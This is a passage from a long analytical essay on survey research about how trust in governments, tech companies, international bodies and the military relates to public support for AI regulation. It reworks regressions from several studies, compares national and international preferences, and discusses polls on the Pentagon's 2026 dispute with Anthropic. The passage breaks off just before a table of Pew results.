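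Believing that AI can be regulated may be a kind of trust, since competence is half of what institutional trust means. Tom's calculation about a federal agency depended on the share of disasters he thought it would prevent, and a person who thinks regulation is impossible has little reason to support it. But people can believe officials have the power to regulate without trusting them to use it well. Lena could answer "yes" to both questions about power and still expect officials to use it to favor their friends. Some people may also believe that somebody can slow AI down because they want it slowed down. Bullock and colleagues caution that their index may be a good proxy for government's competence in enforcing AI rules but a less suitable measure of trust in government more broadly.

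The single question has its own defects. It presents governments as one of the "parts" of AI systems, along with companies, and people rate both on the same kind of scale. Some respondents may have thought of the government as a user of AI, or given similar ratings to everything on the list. Either would inflate the correlation between the two kinds of trust, and b1 falls to zero partly because that correlation is high (0.68). The question also asks about "governments" in general, so an American who trusts the US government and distrusts China's might not know how to answer.

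Adding risk beliefs reduces the index's coefficient for slowing AI from 0.23 to 0.16. The coefficient could fall only because people with higher scores on the index saw more danger than others who had equal trust in companies and AI technologies. The correlations give a coefficient of about 0.12 for the index as a predictor of risk beliefs, and one close to zero for the single question. In the GM food and nanotechnology research, by contrast, people with more trust usually saw less danger. Worried people may have thought more about regulation and concluded that it is possible, so the drop isn't clear evidence that trust in government works by changing how much danger people see.

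### Should trust in AI itself be held constant?

The regression described at the start predicts preferences from trust in government, trust in companies and risk beliefs. Bullock and colleagues' full model adds trust in AI technologies. Some people may trust chatbots because they trust the companies that make them, and if so, controlling for trust in AI removes part of the effect of trust in companies. Trusting a chatbot may also partly mean believing it is safe, in which case the full model in effect controls for risk beliefs twice.

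One argument for including trust in AI technologies comes from the attitude-first account, which holds that people's trust in companies mainly reflects how much they like AI. If so, trust in AI technologies is the best available measure of that liking, and leaving it out makes company trust look more important than it is.

The published correlations are enough to work out what the three-predictor regression would give, without the demographic controls:

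| Measure of trust in government | Outcome | Trust in government (b1) | Trust in companies (b2) | Risk beliefs (b3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-question index | Slowing AI | 0.16 | −0.29 | 0.51 |
| Three-question index | Bans | 0.10 | −0.06 | 0.63 |
| Single question | Slowing AI | 0.04 | −0.23 | 0.52 |
| Single question | Bans | 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.64 |

These figures could be off by a hundredth or two because the correlations are rounded. They show a less even balance between the two kinds of trust than the published model does. For slowing AI, trust in companies matters more than trust in government, especially with the single question, as the asymmetric version of the relative-trust view predicts. With the single question, neither kind of trust predicts views on bans among people who see the same risk.

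Risk beliefs alone account for 36% of the variation in support for slowing AI. Adding both kinds of trust raises that to 40% or 41%, depending on the measure. Risk beliefs alone account for 41% of the variation in support for bans, and trust adds less than one percentage point.

Trust in companies affects support for slowing AI but not for banning the most advanced kinds. This may be because slowing AI would hold back products that companies were already selling in 2023, and people who liked how companies were doing saw no reason to interfere. The bans concerned machines smarter than humans and machines with feelings. Someone could trust OpenAI with a chatbot and still not want anybody to build those. Two of the three bans were also global, so an American's trust in the US government may have seemed irrelevant.

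Respondents did not choose between institutions in either outcome measure, so the survey is better evidence about how strict people want AI policy to be than about who they want in charge.

### Willingness to use AI in Singapore

Pande and Taeihagh (2021), in *Investigating User Acceptance of Autonomous Systems*, surveyed 500 people in Singapore about driverless cars, service robots and other machines that use AI to operate without human intervention. They tested whether five things predicted people's intention to use these systems: expected usefulness, expected ease of use, social influence (whether people who mattered to them would favor using the systems), fear, and trust in the government to handle the technology. Trust in government and social influence had significant positive effects. Fear had a negative effect that wasn't significant.

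Here trust mattered and fear of AI did not, which looks like the reverse of the American result, but the outcome measured was very different. People may ride in a driverless car because they trust the government to have kept dangerous ones off the road, so the same trust could make someone both more willing to use AI and more supportive of regulating it.

The measures of trust and fear also overlap. One trust question was whether the government would be able to manage the risks of autonomous systems. A person's "yes" partly reflects how much danger they expect to remain, which leaves less for the separate fear measure to explain. The fear measure also combined worries about job loss with worries about injury and death. According to Bullock and colleagues, a later article by the same researchers, from 2024, linked acceptance to both perceived risk and trust in the government to regulate.

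### Seven countries in 2025

The regression in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* addresses the question more directly. In December 2025, people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States rated on a 7-point scale how much they agreed that AI requires regulation. The regression compared people with low, neutral and high scores on risk beliefs and on both kinds of trust, and also held constant their country, ideology, knowledge of AI and demographic traits.

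People who saw AI as a risk scored 0.63 points higher than people who saw it as an opportunity. People with high trust in government scored 0.12 points higher than those with low trust, and the same difference for trust in tech firms was 0.13 points, each with a standard error of 0.08. The 95% confidence interval for trust in government runs from about −0.03 to 0.28, so even its upper end is less than half the difference between people who saw AI as a risk and those who saw it as an opportunity.

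Surprisingly, people who trusted tech firms seem to want slightly more regulation here, if anything, whereas Bullock and colleagues found that people who trusted AI companies wanted less. In a second version of the regression, which predicts only whether people agreed that AI requires regulation, those with high trust in tech firms had about 30% higher odds of agreeing, a statistically significant difference.

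The wording probably explains the conflict. Bullock and colleagues asked about regulation that *slows* AI, which companies would probably dislike. The statement "AI requires regulation" doesn't specify what the rules would do or who would write them, so someone can agree with it while thinking of rules written by the companies. General trust may also play a part, since people who trust institutions of all kinds may think regulation usually works.

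Support for regulation also did not rise steadily with perceived risk. People in the middle of the risk scale were 0.21 points less supportive of regulation than those who saw AI as an opportunity. Some of them may have had no view of AI and therefore no strong wish to regulate it. A regression that assumes each step up the risk scale has the same effect, like Bullock and colleagues', would miss this dip.

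### Trust and the choice between government and firms

The same study's experiment did ask people to choose who should make the rules. Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals whose features varied at random, including whether government authorities or technology firms would develop the regulation. Overall, people chose a proposal about 3 percentage points more often when it came from government. Putting safety ahead of innovation made a difference of more than 12 points.

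The preference for government authority was stronger among people who trusted their government more and weaker among people who trusted tech firms more, although even the latter leaned slightly toward government. Both results fit the symmetric version of the relative-trust view. Risk beliefs, in contrast, mainly affected the choice between safety and innovation.

These comparisons don't hold risk constant, but the earlier formula suggests that doing so might not change much. Let r1 now be the correlation between trust in government and choosing government, r2 the correlation between risk beliefs and choosing government, and r12 the correlation between trust and risk beliefs. If r2 is close to zero, the formula reduces to

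b1 = r1 / (1 − r12²)

which is never smaller than r1. With an r12 of −0.3, for instance, the coefficient would be about 10% *larger* than the correlation. Risk beliefs can explain away the link between trust and a preference only if they are related to that preference themselves.

Differences between countries are a bigger worry. The researchers divided respondents at the median level of trust. If they used one median for all seven countries, the high-trust group may contain a disproportionate number of Chinese respondents, who also had the strongest preference for government authority. Trust would then appear to affect the choice even if it made no difference within any country. The researchers also measured trust after the experiment, and choosing between governments and firms across eighteen proposals could have affected how much people said they trusted each. They describe these comparisons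 as exploratory and warn that they made several.

Existing data allow a better test, because the same 14,239 people reported both kinds of trust, their risk beliefs and their choices. A single regression of those choices could let the appeal of government-made rules vary with trust in government, trust in tech firms and risk beliefs together, with separate estimates for each country. If people who trusted government more still favored government, and people who trusted firms more still favored firms, then relative trust would predict whom people want in charge among those with the same risk beliefs, even where it only weakly predicts how much regulation they want.

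## Does trust explain the choice between national and international control?

People who want rules for AI may want each country to make its own or many countries to agree on common ones. Trust is harder to define here than in the choice between government and companies, because people may have opinions about their own government, international bodies and the other countries that would sign an agreement.

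### A seven-country experiment

In the experiment in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, by the political scientists Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg, each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI. Three pairs were about AI in the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare. Each proposal specified its purpose (safety or innovation), who would develop it (government authorities or technology firms) and whether it would regulate AI at the national or international level. The introduction described national rules as ones that each country sets and international rules as ones that many countries agree on.

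The table gives the effect of each feature in percentage points. For example, Germans chose a proposal 4.2 points more often when its rules were international than when they were national. An asterisk marks a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

| Country | Respondents | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 2,066 | 9.3* | −2.6* | 4.6* |
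| China | 2,036 | 1.3 | 10.5* | −4.0* |
| Germany | 2,010 | 21.0* | 5.7* | 4.2* |
| India | 2,060 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 5.4* |
| South Africa | 2,026 | 14.2* | −3.0 | 7.0* |
| United Kingdom | 2,029 | 22.2* | 5.2* | 3.4* |
| United States | 2,012 | 16.8* | 2.8* | 0.4 |
| All seven | 14,239 | 12.5* | 2.9* | 2.9* |

People in five countries preferred international rules, people in China preferred national ones, and Americans had no clear preference. Overall, whether the rules were national or international mattered about as much as who developed them, and less than a quarter as much as their purpose.

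These figures slightly understate the preference, because the proposals in a pair were often both national or both international, and then the level couldn't affect the choice. The survey had eight possible proposals and never paired one with itself, so each could face seven others, three of which shared its level. Dividing the overall effect of 2.9 points by the remaining four-sevenths gives 5.1 points. So when people chose between a national and an international proposal, they picked the international one about 52.6% of the time and the national one 47.4%. The same calculation gives roughly 61% for safety and 39% for innovation.

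Such a small preference may not be a settled opinion. Lundgren and Tallberg showed the three subjects in random order, and the effect of international rules was 2.8 points larger for the last subject a person saw than for the first, which implies it grew from about 2 points to about 5. Perhaps some people had never thought about international rules for AI and came to like them more after seeing the option several times.

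The effect was also larger for warfare (5.0 points) than for the workplace (2.2) or policing (1.6). Military AI affects other countries, which is a good reason to want common rules. But the introduction to the warfare questions mentioned arms races and international laws of war, which may have made people think of international rules.

"International" in this experiment covers more than multilateral governance. In half of the international proposals, technology firms would develop the rules, so those proposals were closer to global industry standards than to a treaty. People preferred international rules by about the same amount whoever developed them. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how much people want common rules than of whether they want governments to run AI together.

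### Two predictions about trust

Research on the European Union (EU) offers two theories of how trust in national governments relates to trust in international institutions, which a blog post from the London School of Economics (LSE) contrasts. According to congruence theory, the two rise and fall together, so an American who distrusts the US government will probably also distrust an international body that controls AI. According to compensation theory, people who distrust their own government turn to international institutions to make up for its failings, so the same American should welcome such a body.

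Muñoz, Torcal and Bonet (2011), in *Institutional trust and multilevel government in the European Union*, found that people who trusted their own country's institutions tended to trust the EU's as well. But living in a country whose institutions worked well and were widely trusted made people trust the European Parliament less.

The two findings can both be true. Suppose 80% of people in one country trust their government and rate the European Parliament 5 out of 10, while the other 20% rate it 3. The average is 4.6. In a second country, only 20% trust their government. They rate the Parliament 7 and everyone else rates it 5, so the average is 5.4. Within each country, people who trust their government rate the Parliament higher, but its average rating is higher in the country with less trust.

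People who trust their national institutions also tend to trust international ones. Political scientists have found this link for the EU, the United Nations (UN), the International Monetary Fund and the World Trade Organization. One explanation is that some people trust others in general and extend that trust to institutions at every level. This is more plausible than the view that people know little about these distant bodies and judge them by the government they know. If that view were right, the link should be weaker among people who follow politics closely, and the evidence doesn't show that it is.

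A choice between national and international control depends on the difference in a person's trust in the two institutions, so we couldn't predict it from even a strong link between trust in government and trust in the UN. Suppose everyone's trust in the UN, on a scale from 0 to 10, equals 2 plus 0.4 times their trust in their own government. Maria gives her government 8, so she gives the UN 5.2. Lena gives her government 2, so she gives the UN 2.8. Maria trusts the UN more than Lena does, as congruence theory predicts. But if relative trust decides the choice, Maria will choose national control and Lena international control, as compensation theory predicts. Whenever trust in the UN rises by less than one point for each extra point of trust in government, people who trust their government more have a weaker reason to prefer the UN.

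### Whom people trust to regulate AI in 25 countries

In 2025, Pew asked people whether they trusted their own country, the EU, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. Pew surveyed 28,333 adults in 24 countries and ran two surveys of Americans, according to IT-Online, a technology news site. *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) covers the question about people's own country, and *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (Pew Research Center, 2025) covers the rest. Each median below is the figure for the middle country when all 25 are ranked.

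| Regulator | Trust (median) | Don't trust (median) | Americans who trust | Americans who don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own country | 55% | 32% | 44% | 47% |
| EU | 53% | 34% | 43% | 40% |
| United States | 37% | 48% | 44% | 47% |
| China | 27% | 60% | 13% | 76% |

The survey includes both types of people that the theories describe. Only 22% of Greeks trust their own country to regulate AI, the lowest share in the survey, while about 40% trust the EU, so at least 18% must trust the EU but not Greece. In Germany, about two-thirds or more trust their own country and around 70% trust the EU, so more than a third must trust both.

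Germans trust both their own country and the EU more than Greeks do. This is the opposite of what Muñoz and colleagues found when they compared countries, but two countries aren't enough to overturn their result. Greece is also unusual because the EU demanded painful spending cuts there during the debt crisis, which may have damaged Greeks' trust in both their country and the EU.

Politics affects these answers too. In most of the countries, supporters of the governing party are more likely than other people to trust their country to regulate AI. In the United States, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats do. Distrust of one's own government does not necessarily lead people to trust the EU instead. Only 43% of people who favor Alternative for Germany (AfD), a right-wing populist opposition party, trust the EU to regulate AI, compared with 78% of other Germans. AfD supporters are more likely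 than other Germans to trust the United States. In 15 countries, people on the right are also more likely than people on the left to trust the United States. In Australia, 53% of people on the right do, compared with 15% on the left. People who look abroad for a regulator seem to want one that shares their politics.

Greeks' trust in AI regulators also varies with their feelings about AI. Among those who feel more excited than worried about it, 62% trust the EU to regulate it, compared with 30% of those who feel more worried. The gap for trust in Greece's own regulation is similar, at 35 points. People who trust national regulators of AI may therefore also trust international ones partly because they are enthusiastic about the technology, which would fit the attitude-first account.

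Pew didn't ask which regulator people would choose, but its results can be compared with the experiment's. Americans trust their own country and the EU about equally to regulate AI, and in the experiment they had no clear preference between national and international rules, which fits the relative-trust view. The results from India don't fit it, because 89% of Indians trust their own country to regulate AI, the highest share in Pew's survey, yet they preferred international rules. Most South Africans also trust their own country, and they had the strongest preference for international rules.

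China makes the pattern even harder to explain by trust. In KPMG's 2023 figures, confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI was highest in China and second highest in India, but the two publics made opposite choices in the experiment. One possible reason is that Indians and South Africans mostly use AI models built abroad. Even regulators they trust have little power over laboratories in California or Beijing.

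### What trust predicts among individuals

Lundgren and Tallberg examined trust, but only in exploratory comparisons. Their preregistered hypothesis was about internationalism, which they measured by asking whether a person's country should work with others to solve global problems "even if this reduces" its national sovereignty. People who agreed clearly preferred international rules for AI, while people who disagreed had essentially no preference. Internationalism is a weak explanation, because the question used to measure it is close to a general version of the choice between national and international control, and it leaves open why some people are internationalists.

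People with above-median trust in the UN had a slightly stronger preference for international rules than everyone else. This result has the same weaknesses as the study's comparisons by trust in government. The proposals also didn't mention the UN, so someone might like international rules but think the UN is the wrong body to write them.

Published correlations allow an indirect test of whether trust explains the choice between national and international rules, using internationalism as a proxy for that choice. Internationalism correlates at 0.01 with trust in government, 0.15 with trust in technology companies and −0.09 with perceived AI risk. Congruence theory predicts a positive correlation with trust in government and compensation theory predicts a negative one, so the near-zero correlation supports neither.

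General trust could be hiding something, as it did in Bullock and colleagues' data. Trust in government correlates at 0.44 with trust in technology companies and at −0.26 with perceived risk, and the last two correlate at −0.37. A regression with all three predictors would then give these standardized coefficients:

| Predictor of internationalism | Correlation on its own | Coefficient with the other two held constant |
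|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | 0.01 | −0.08 |
| Trust in technology companies | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Perceived AI risk | −0.09 | −0.05 |

Among people who trust technology companies equally and see the same risk in AI, those who trust their government more are very slightly less internationalist (−0.08), which slightly favors compensation theory. But the three predictors together account for only about 3% of the variation in internationalism, and the correlations combine data from seven countries. If people in China trust their government more than people in the other countries do and are less willing to give up sovereignty, that difference alone might produce the association.

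Fear of AI also doesn't seem to make people favor international control. The coefficient for perceived risk is small and in the opposite direction. In the experiment, risk beliefs also had less effect on this choice than on the choice between safety and innovation. Fear may make people want strict rules without affecting whether they want those rules set nationally or internationally.

### Rivalry with China

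Lundgren and Tallberg suggest another explanation. China and the United States are the two dominant AI powers, and they were the only countries in the experiment where the public didn't prefer international rules. People in a leading country may feel that common rules would take away their advantage.

Rivalry can't fully explain these preferences, because the Chinese and American publics responded differently. On warfare, where rivalry should matter most, the Chinese strongly preferred national rules and Americans were indifferent. With only two rivals in the sample, it is also impossible to separate the effect of rivalry from everything else that distinguishes China and the United States from the other five countries.

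Many Americans want the United States to lead in AI, but surveys show no clear sign that rivalry with other countries turns them against international control. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, and another 34% said it was somewhat important. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call it extremely or very important (54% to 34%). In RAND's 2025 survey, people who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about Chinese leadership, which suggests that the worry is about China in general. As described earlier, people with that worry were more likely to choose American institutions to manage AI, but the worry had no clear link to choosing a multinational partnership.

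Pew also found that 36% of Americans think China is ahead in AI and only 12% think the United States is. This complicates the argument from rivalry, because someone who wants the United States to outcompete China might reject a treaty that holds both countries back if they think the United States is ahead, but welcome it if they think China is.

The choice between national and international control depends largely on whether people expect China to keep an agreement. Suppose Maria thinks a treaty would prevent 10 units of harm if both countries obeyed it, but would cause the United States 20 units of harm if China secretly broke it and pulled ahead. If *p* is the chance that China complies, she should support the treaty when 10*p* is greater than 20(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above two-thirds. If inspectors could catch cheating early enough to limit the harm to 5 units, she should support it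 when *p* is above one-third.

This calculation depends on Maria's trust in China and in the inspectors, and hardly at all on her confidence in her own government. Rivalry is therefore partly a matter of trust, though not the kind that congruence and compensation theory are about. Since only 13% of Americans trust China even to regulate AI effectively, many would probably want strong inspections before supporting an agreement with it. They might feel differently about an agreement among allies, and "international" in the experiment could mean either kind.

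Researchers are beginning to measure this kind of trust. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) uses a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Taiwan and the United States. The survey covers trust in major powers and confidence in the international order, but the paper examines support for military uses of AI, so it can't show whether people who distrust China are less willing to share control of AI with China.

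### When people have to consider the costs

International control could mean slower decisions, foreign inspectors in a country's data centers or rules its voters don't want. The proposals in the experiment mentioned none of these drawbacks. Only the question about internationalism mentioned one, the loss of some sovereignty. The people unwilling to accept that loss were the ones who had essentially no preference for international AI rules.

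Pollsters have been more willing to state the costs of strict *domestic* rules, and most respondents still support those rules. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes an April 2026 Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters. A majority preferred stricter regulation even if the United States might lose its lead to China, and more Republicans took that side than opposed it. These voters probably did care about keeping that lead. In the company's survey a year earlier, majorities wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress, but a majority also preferred stricter rules at home even if they made American companies less competitive. In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

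A poll from March 2026 provides weaker support. Jones (2026) reports in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* that more Americans backed guardrails for AI than thought it important to lead China in technology. People could agree with both, so the comparison doesn't show which they would give up. The Human Artistry Campaign, which commissioned the poll, represents musicians, actors and writers whose work AI threatens.

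Americans who would risk falling behind China to have domestic AI rules have less competitive reason to reject a treaty that would also restrict China, provided they think China would comply. But they might still reject it because it would give other countries a say in what American companies may build.

International cooperation seems to be less popular than domestic rules, even when it involves only friendly countries. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, which advocates AI safety measures, 55% supported coordinating with allies on AI standards and 26% opposed it. Mandatory safety testing before a model's release had 71% support and 13% opposition. Among Navigator's respondents, 33% chose a new federal agency as a trusted regulator and 21% chose an international organization.

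## Trust in the military, and how AI researchers differ from the public

A government can give control of AI to a civilian agency or to its armed forces, and people may trust one far more than the other. In the 2018 GovAI survey, 49% of Americans had confidence in the US military to develop AI in the public's interest, but only 30% had confidence in the "civilian government". Machine learning researchers seem to have the opposite ranking. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues found in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that these researchers trust governments more than militaries.

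Suppose Tom distrusts federal agencies but trusts the army completely. He might oppose a licensing agency for AI and support a military laboratory that builds the most advanced models, although both are forms of state-led governance. A single survey score for his trust in "the government" would be misleading about at least one of these preferences. Zhang and Dafoe asked about the military separately, but their regression combined it with the civilian government, the FBI, the CIA and the National Security Agency, so even if it did measure trust, it couldn't show whether trust in the military matters.

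Americans also seem to trust the military less with AI than they do in general. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey published in 2019 in which 83% of US adults had at least a fair amount of confidence in the military to act in the public's best interest. They suggest that this confidence may explain why the military did so well in the 2018 survey. But if the two surveys had described the same people, at least four in ten of those who trusted the military in general would not have trusted it to develop AI.

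### The survey of machine learning researchers

In September and October 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. They invited 3,030 researchers, and 524 (17%) answered at least part of the survey. One in ten respondents won a $250 gift card.

The survey asked researchers to suppose that an organization was "in a position to strongly shape the development and use of advanced AI" and to rate how much they would trust it to do so in the public's best interests, from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal). Each person rated five organizations drawn at random.

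AI researchers gave scientific associations and intergovernmental research organizations such as CERN trust scores above 2, followed by the European Union at 1.98, the Partnership on AI at 1.89 and the United Nations at 1.74. They had moderate trust in most Western technology companies, rating OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft relatively high and Facebook low. They also gave state institutions low ratings, and trusted the military of the country they worked in less than its government.

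Researchers working in the United States gave the US military an average trust rating of 0.73, while the American public had given it 1.56. Researchers, including those working in other countries, rated the UN higher than the American public did, whose average was 1.06. The public therefore rated the US military half a point above the UN, while researchers rated it about a point below. If relative trust decides the choice between national and international control, researchers should choose international control much more often than the public does, but Zhang and colleagues didn't ask researchers to choose.

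### Do researchers refuse military work because they distrust the military?

The survey also asked whether researchers supported or opposed other researchers in their country working on military AI. Each respondent saw two of three uses:

| Use of AI | Average, from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support) | Strongly oppose | Opponents who would do nothing if their employer took it on |
|---|---|---|---|
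| Lethal autonomous weapons | −1.3 | 58% | Under 1% |
| Surveillance for intelligence agencies | −0.3 | 20% | 3.5% |
| Military logistics | 0.5 | 6% | 7.5% |

Thirty-one percent of researchers said they would resign, or threaten to, if their organization decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. Google employees had already protested military work in 2018, when about 3,000 signed a petition against Project Maven, a Defense Department project that used AI to interpret images. Google decided not to renew the contract, a decision that 59% of the surveyed researchers supported and 9% opposed.

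The article's main text doesn't report whether the researchers who trusted the military least were also the most opposed to this work, so we can't tell from it whether distrust explains their objections. Others can't easily find out, because Zhang and colleagues withheld the individual answers to protect respondents' privacy.

Distrust seems to be only part of the explanation. On average, researchers slightly favored work on the logistics software and strongly opposed work on the weapons, even though the same army would use both. Distrust could still matter more for weapons, since an army can do far more harm by misusing them than by misusing logistics software.

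### What the gap between researchers and the public means

A response rate of 17% raises the possibility that researchers who dislike the military were simply keener to answer. This would have to be a very large effect to explain the whole gap. Suppose the response rate among researchers in the United States was also 17%. For all the invited researchers there to match the public's average of 1.56, those who didn't respond would have to average

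(1.56 − 0.17 × 0.73) / 0.83 ≈ 1.73

For non-response to explain the gap between AI researchers and the public, the researchers who didn't answer would have to trust the military more than the public does, and a full point more than those who did answer. Zhang and colleagues found that respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in universities, but saw no sign of serious response bias.

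The difference in wording is a bigger problem. In the 2018 survey, the public answered a question about developing AI, after examples such as spam filters and translation. The AI researchers had to imagine an organization with great influence over *advanced* AI. Someone could trust the army to develop AI but not to have that much influence over advanced AI. But wording can't fully explain the difference in trust either, because the researchers rated the UN higher than the public did, even though they had to imagine it with the same influence.

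Researchers also saw less need for protection from China, rating the importance of managing risks from US-China competition over AI at 1.77 out of 3, compared with 2.52 among the public. People who worry about Chinese AI have an obvious reason to want a strong American military that uses AI. Zhang and colleagues caution that the question's wording may explain the low rating, since researchers might take the rivalry seriously but doubt that "tech companies and governments" can manage it.

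Should the public defer to the researchers? They know much better than most people what AI can do, and many know the companies from the inside. But knowing how to train a model doesn't tell anyone how generals will behave. The organizations they trusted most were scientific ones, which are largely run by people like themselves. Some respondents also worked for the companies they were rating. (Employment doesn't seem to explain their views on weapons, which both academic and industry researchers opposed more than any other military use.)

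People also choose their professions, and those who dislike the armed forces may prefer a career in machine learning to one in defense. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 100 national security practitioners about advanced AI. They are experts too, and would presumably trust the military more than machine learning researchers do. Zhang and colleagues compared the 2019 sample, which was 91% male, with the American public as a whole. A fairer test of how technical knowledge affects trust would compare researchers with other people of the same age, education and nationality.

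AI researchers could still help test the relative-trust view, because they can judge more of AI for themselves than the public can and so should rely less on trust. The test would require a survey that asked both groups the same questions about trust and control.

### Later surveys of researchers

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent survey of AI researchers, but it doesn't show whether they still distrust the military. It analyzes answers from 4,260 people who had posted papers on AI and related fields online. The response rate was 7.6%. The survey ran in June and July 2024, well before the Pentagon's public dispute with Anthropic, although the results weren't published until March 2026.

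Their survey asked how government funding should change for different kinds of AI research. Researchers clearly favored health care and education and were much less enthusiastic about military AI. That is consistent with the 2019 results, but someone can trust the military and still think health care needs the money more.

Most of these researchers also thought the technology industry had too big a role in setting priorities for AI research. They may still have trusted Western companies moderately, as they did in 2019, because someone can trust a company's intentions but want it to have less influence over science.

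Fear of AI probably doesn't explain researchers' distrust of the military. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, only 9% of researchers thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in a 2023 survey. If people trusted the institutions around AI mainly because they liked the technology, as the attitude-first account suggests, researchers should have trusted the military more than the public did. The comparison is rough because the surveys come from different years and countries.

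Researchers and the public may still want similar policies. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a 2025 Pew survey in which 1,013 AI experts were more optimistic about AI than the public, but both groups wanted more regulation. If experts still trust the military much less than the public does, that difference apparently doesn't prevent this agreement, though the two groups might disagree about who should enforce the rules.

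### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The public's high regard for the military in 2018 might suggest that Americans would side with it in a dispute with an AI company. Such a dispute arose in early 2026. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported in February that the Pentagon was pressing four leading AI labs to allow military use of their tools for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused. According to Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to end the company's $200 million contract, and Anthropic held to two conditions: no fully autonomous weapons and no mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk.

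More Americans took the company's side than the military's. YouGov's *Many Americans think AI companies should be able to limit how US military uses tools* (2026), a poll from March 6–9, found that 44% said AI companies should be able to restrict how the military uses their tools, while 25% said the military should be able to use them any way it wants. The ITIF poll from February had found 53% and 29% on a similar question. Among people who took a side, 64% supported the companies in the YouGov poll and 65% did in the ITIF poll. Change Research surveyed 1,541 registered voters in March and found that nearly half sided with Anthropic over Hegseth.

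These results are hard to explain if people simply back the institution they trust more in general. If confidence in the military was still near 83%, at least 58% of Americans trusted it but didn't want it to use AI tools however it liked. Some of them may trust soldiers but not the politician who runs the Pentagon, and others may think even a trustworthy military needs limits.

The poll questions also combined the companies' authority with limits that many people support for their own sake. ARI's *Three Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (2026) reports a poll of 2,200 adults, though ARI is hardly neutral, since one of its vice presidents signed a letter asking Congress to investigate the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. A person who opposes autonomous weapons had a reason to side with Anthropic regardless of whom they trusted. The Pentagon said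 it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that operate without human involvement. According to the German broadcaster DW, its spokesman said it would not let any company dictate terms. By the Pentagon's account, the dispute was about who sets the terms, and the polls measure opinion on that question least clearly.

A better question would describe a company refusing to help the military with something popular, such as planning evacuations. If people still sided with the company, that would be evidence that they want companies to have a veto. In ITIF's poll, 67% said that companies have a *responsibility* to set limits even when the government disagrees, 14 points more than the share who said companies should have the right to restrict surveillance and weapons. Many people may also have formed their opinion on the spot, since 56% had heard little or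 nothing about the dispute (ITIF polling memo, 2026).

### Does trust in the military predict support for military AI?

None of these surveys measures both trust in the armed forces and the form of AI governance people want. The closest evidence comes from *Beyond Killer Robots*, which surveyed people in nine countries in January 2026. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, ranging from analyzing satellite images to a defense system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. They also rated how much they trusted the United States, China and Russia to behave responsibly in the world.

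Among Americans, each extra point of trust in the United States was associated with 0.06 points more support for military AI, with both measured on 7-point scales. This implies a difference of about 0.4 points between people with no trust and people with complete trust. Support varied more with willingness to use military force and with how much benefit people saw in AI. Across all nine countries, the same calculation gives a difference of about 1 point between those least and most willing to use military force, and 2.7 points between those who saw the least and the most benefit in AI.

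The regression held risk beliefs constant, so the small link with trust isn't just a result of trusting people seeing less danger in AI. But trust in a country's conduct abroad is a poor measure of trust in its army, and the analysis of the link within each country was only exploratory. Accepting the military's use of AI is also different from wanting the military to control it. Someone could approve of the army using AI to read satellite images but want a civilian agency to license the model.

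Unexpectedly, people who saw more risk in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. Perhaps they think rivals will build dangerous AI anyway, so their own army needs it too. Or perhaps people who think AI is powerful expect it to be both dangerous and useful. Fear of AI may make people want strict rules for companies without making them want the same restraint from their own military.

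In all nine countries, the public was least supportive of the system that kills without human intervention, and researchers in 2019 also opposed lethal autonomous weapons most. But the public was more permissive overall, and its average support for that system fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom. Greater trust in the military could explain this, but so could the difference in the questions. The public was asked about a defensive system, while the researchers judged whether their colleagues should work on autonomous weapons at all.

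A survey would have to ask about the armed forces and civilian agencies separately to find out whether people who trust the military also want it to control AI. It could then offer a choice between a military laboratory, a civilian regulator and company rules, and compare the answers of people who see the same risk in AI. If those who trust the military chose the laboratory and rejected the regulator, pollsters could no longer treat trust in "the government" as a single predictor.

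## Does trust shape the preference, or do party and events shape both?

Maria trusts the federal government and wants it to license AI models. She may want licensing because she trusts the government. Or she may have wanted strict rules first, then come to trust the government because only it could impose them. Or she may support the president's party, which leads her to approve of both the government and whatever it proposes. She would give a pollster the same two answers in all three cases, so we can't tell from a single survey which explanation is right.

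The explanations predict different responses from Maria when the other party wins the White House. If trust drives her preference, she should lose confidence in the government and then support the license less. If she wanted strict rules all along, she should still want them. If she takes her views from her party, she should want whatever its leaders now recommend. The United States had such a change on January 20, 2025, when Republican Donald Trump succeeded Democrat Joe Biden.

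### Trust before and after January 2025

In 2024 and again in February 2026, Pew asked Americans how confident they were in the US government to regulate AI effectively and in US companies to develop and use it responsibly. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, report these shares with little or no confidence:

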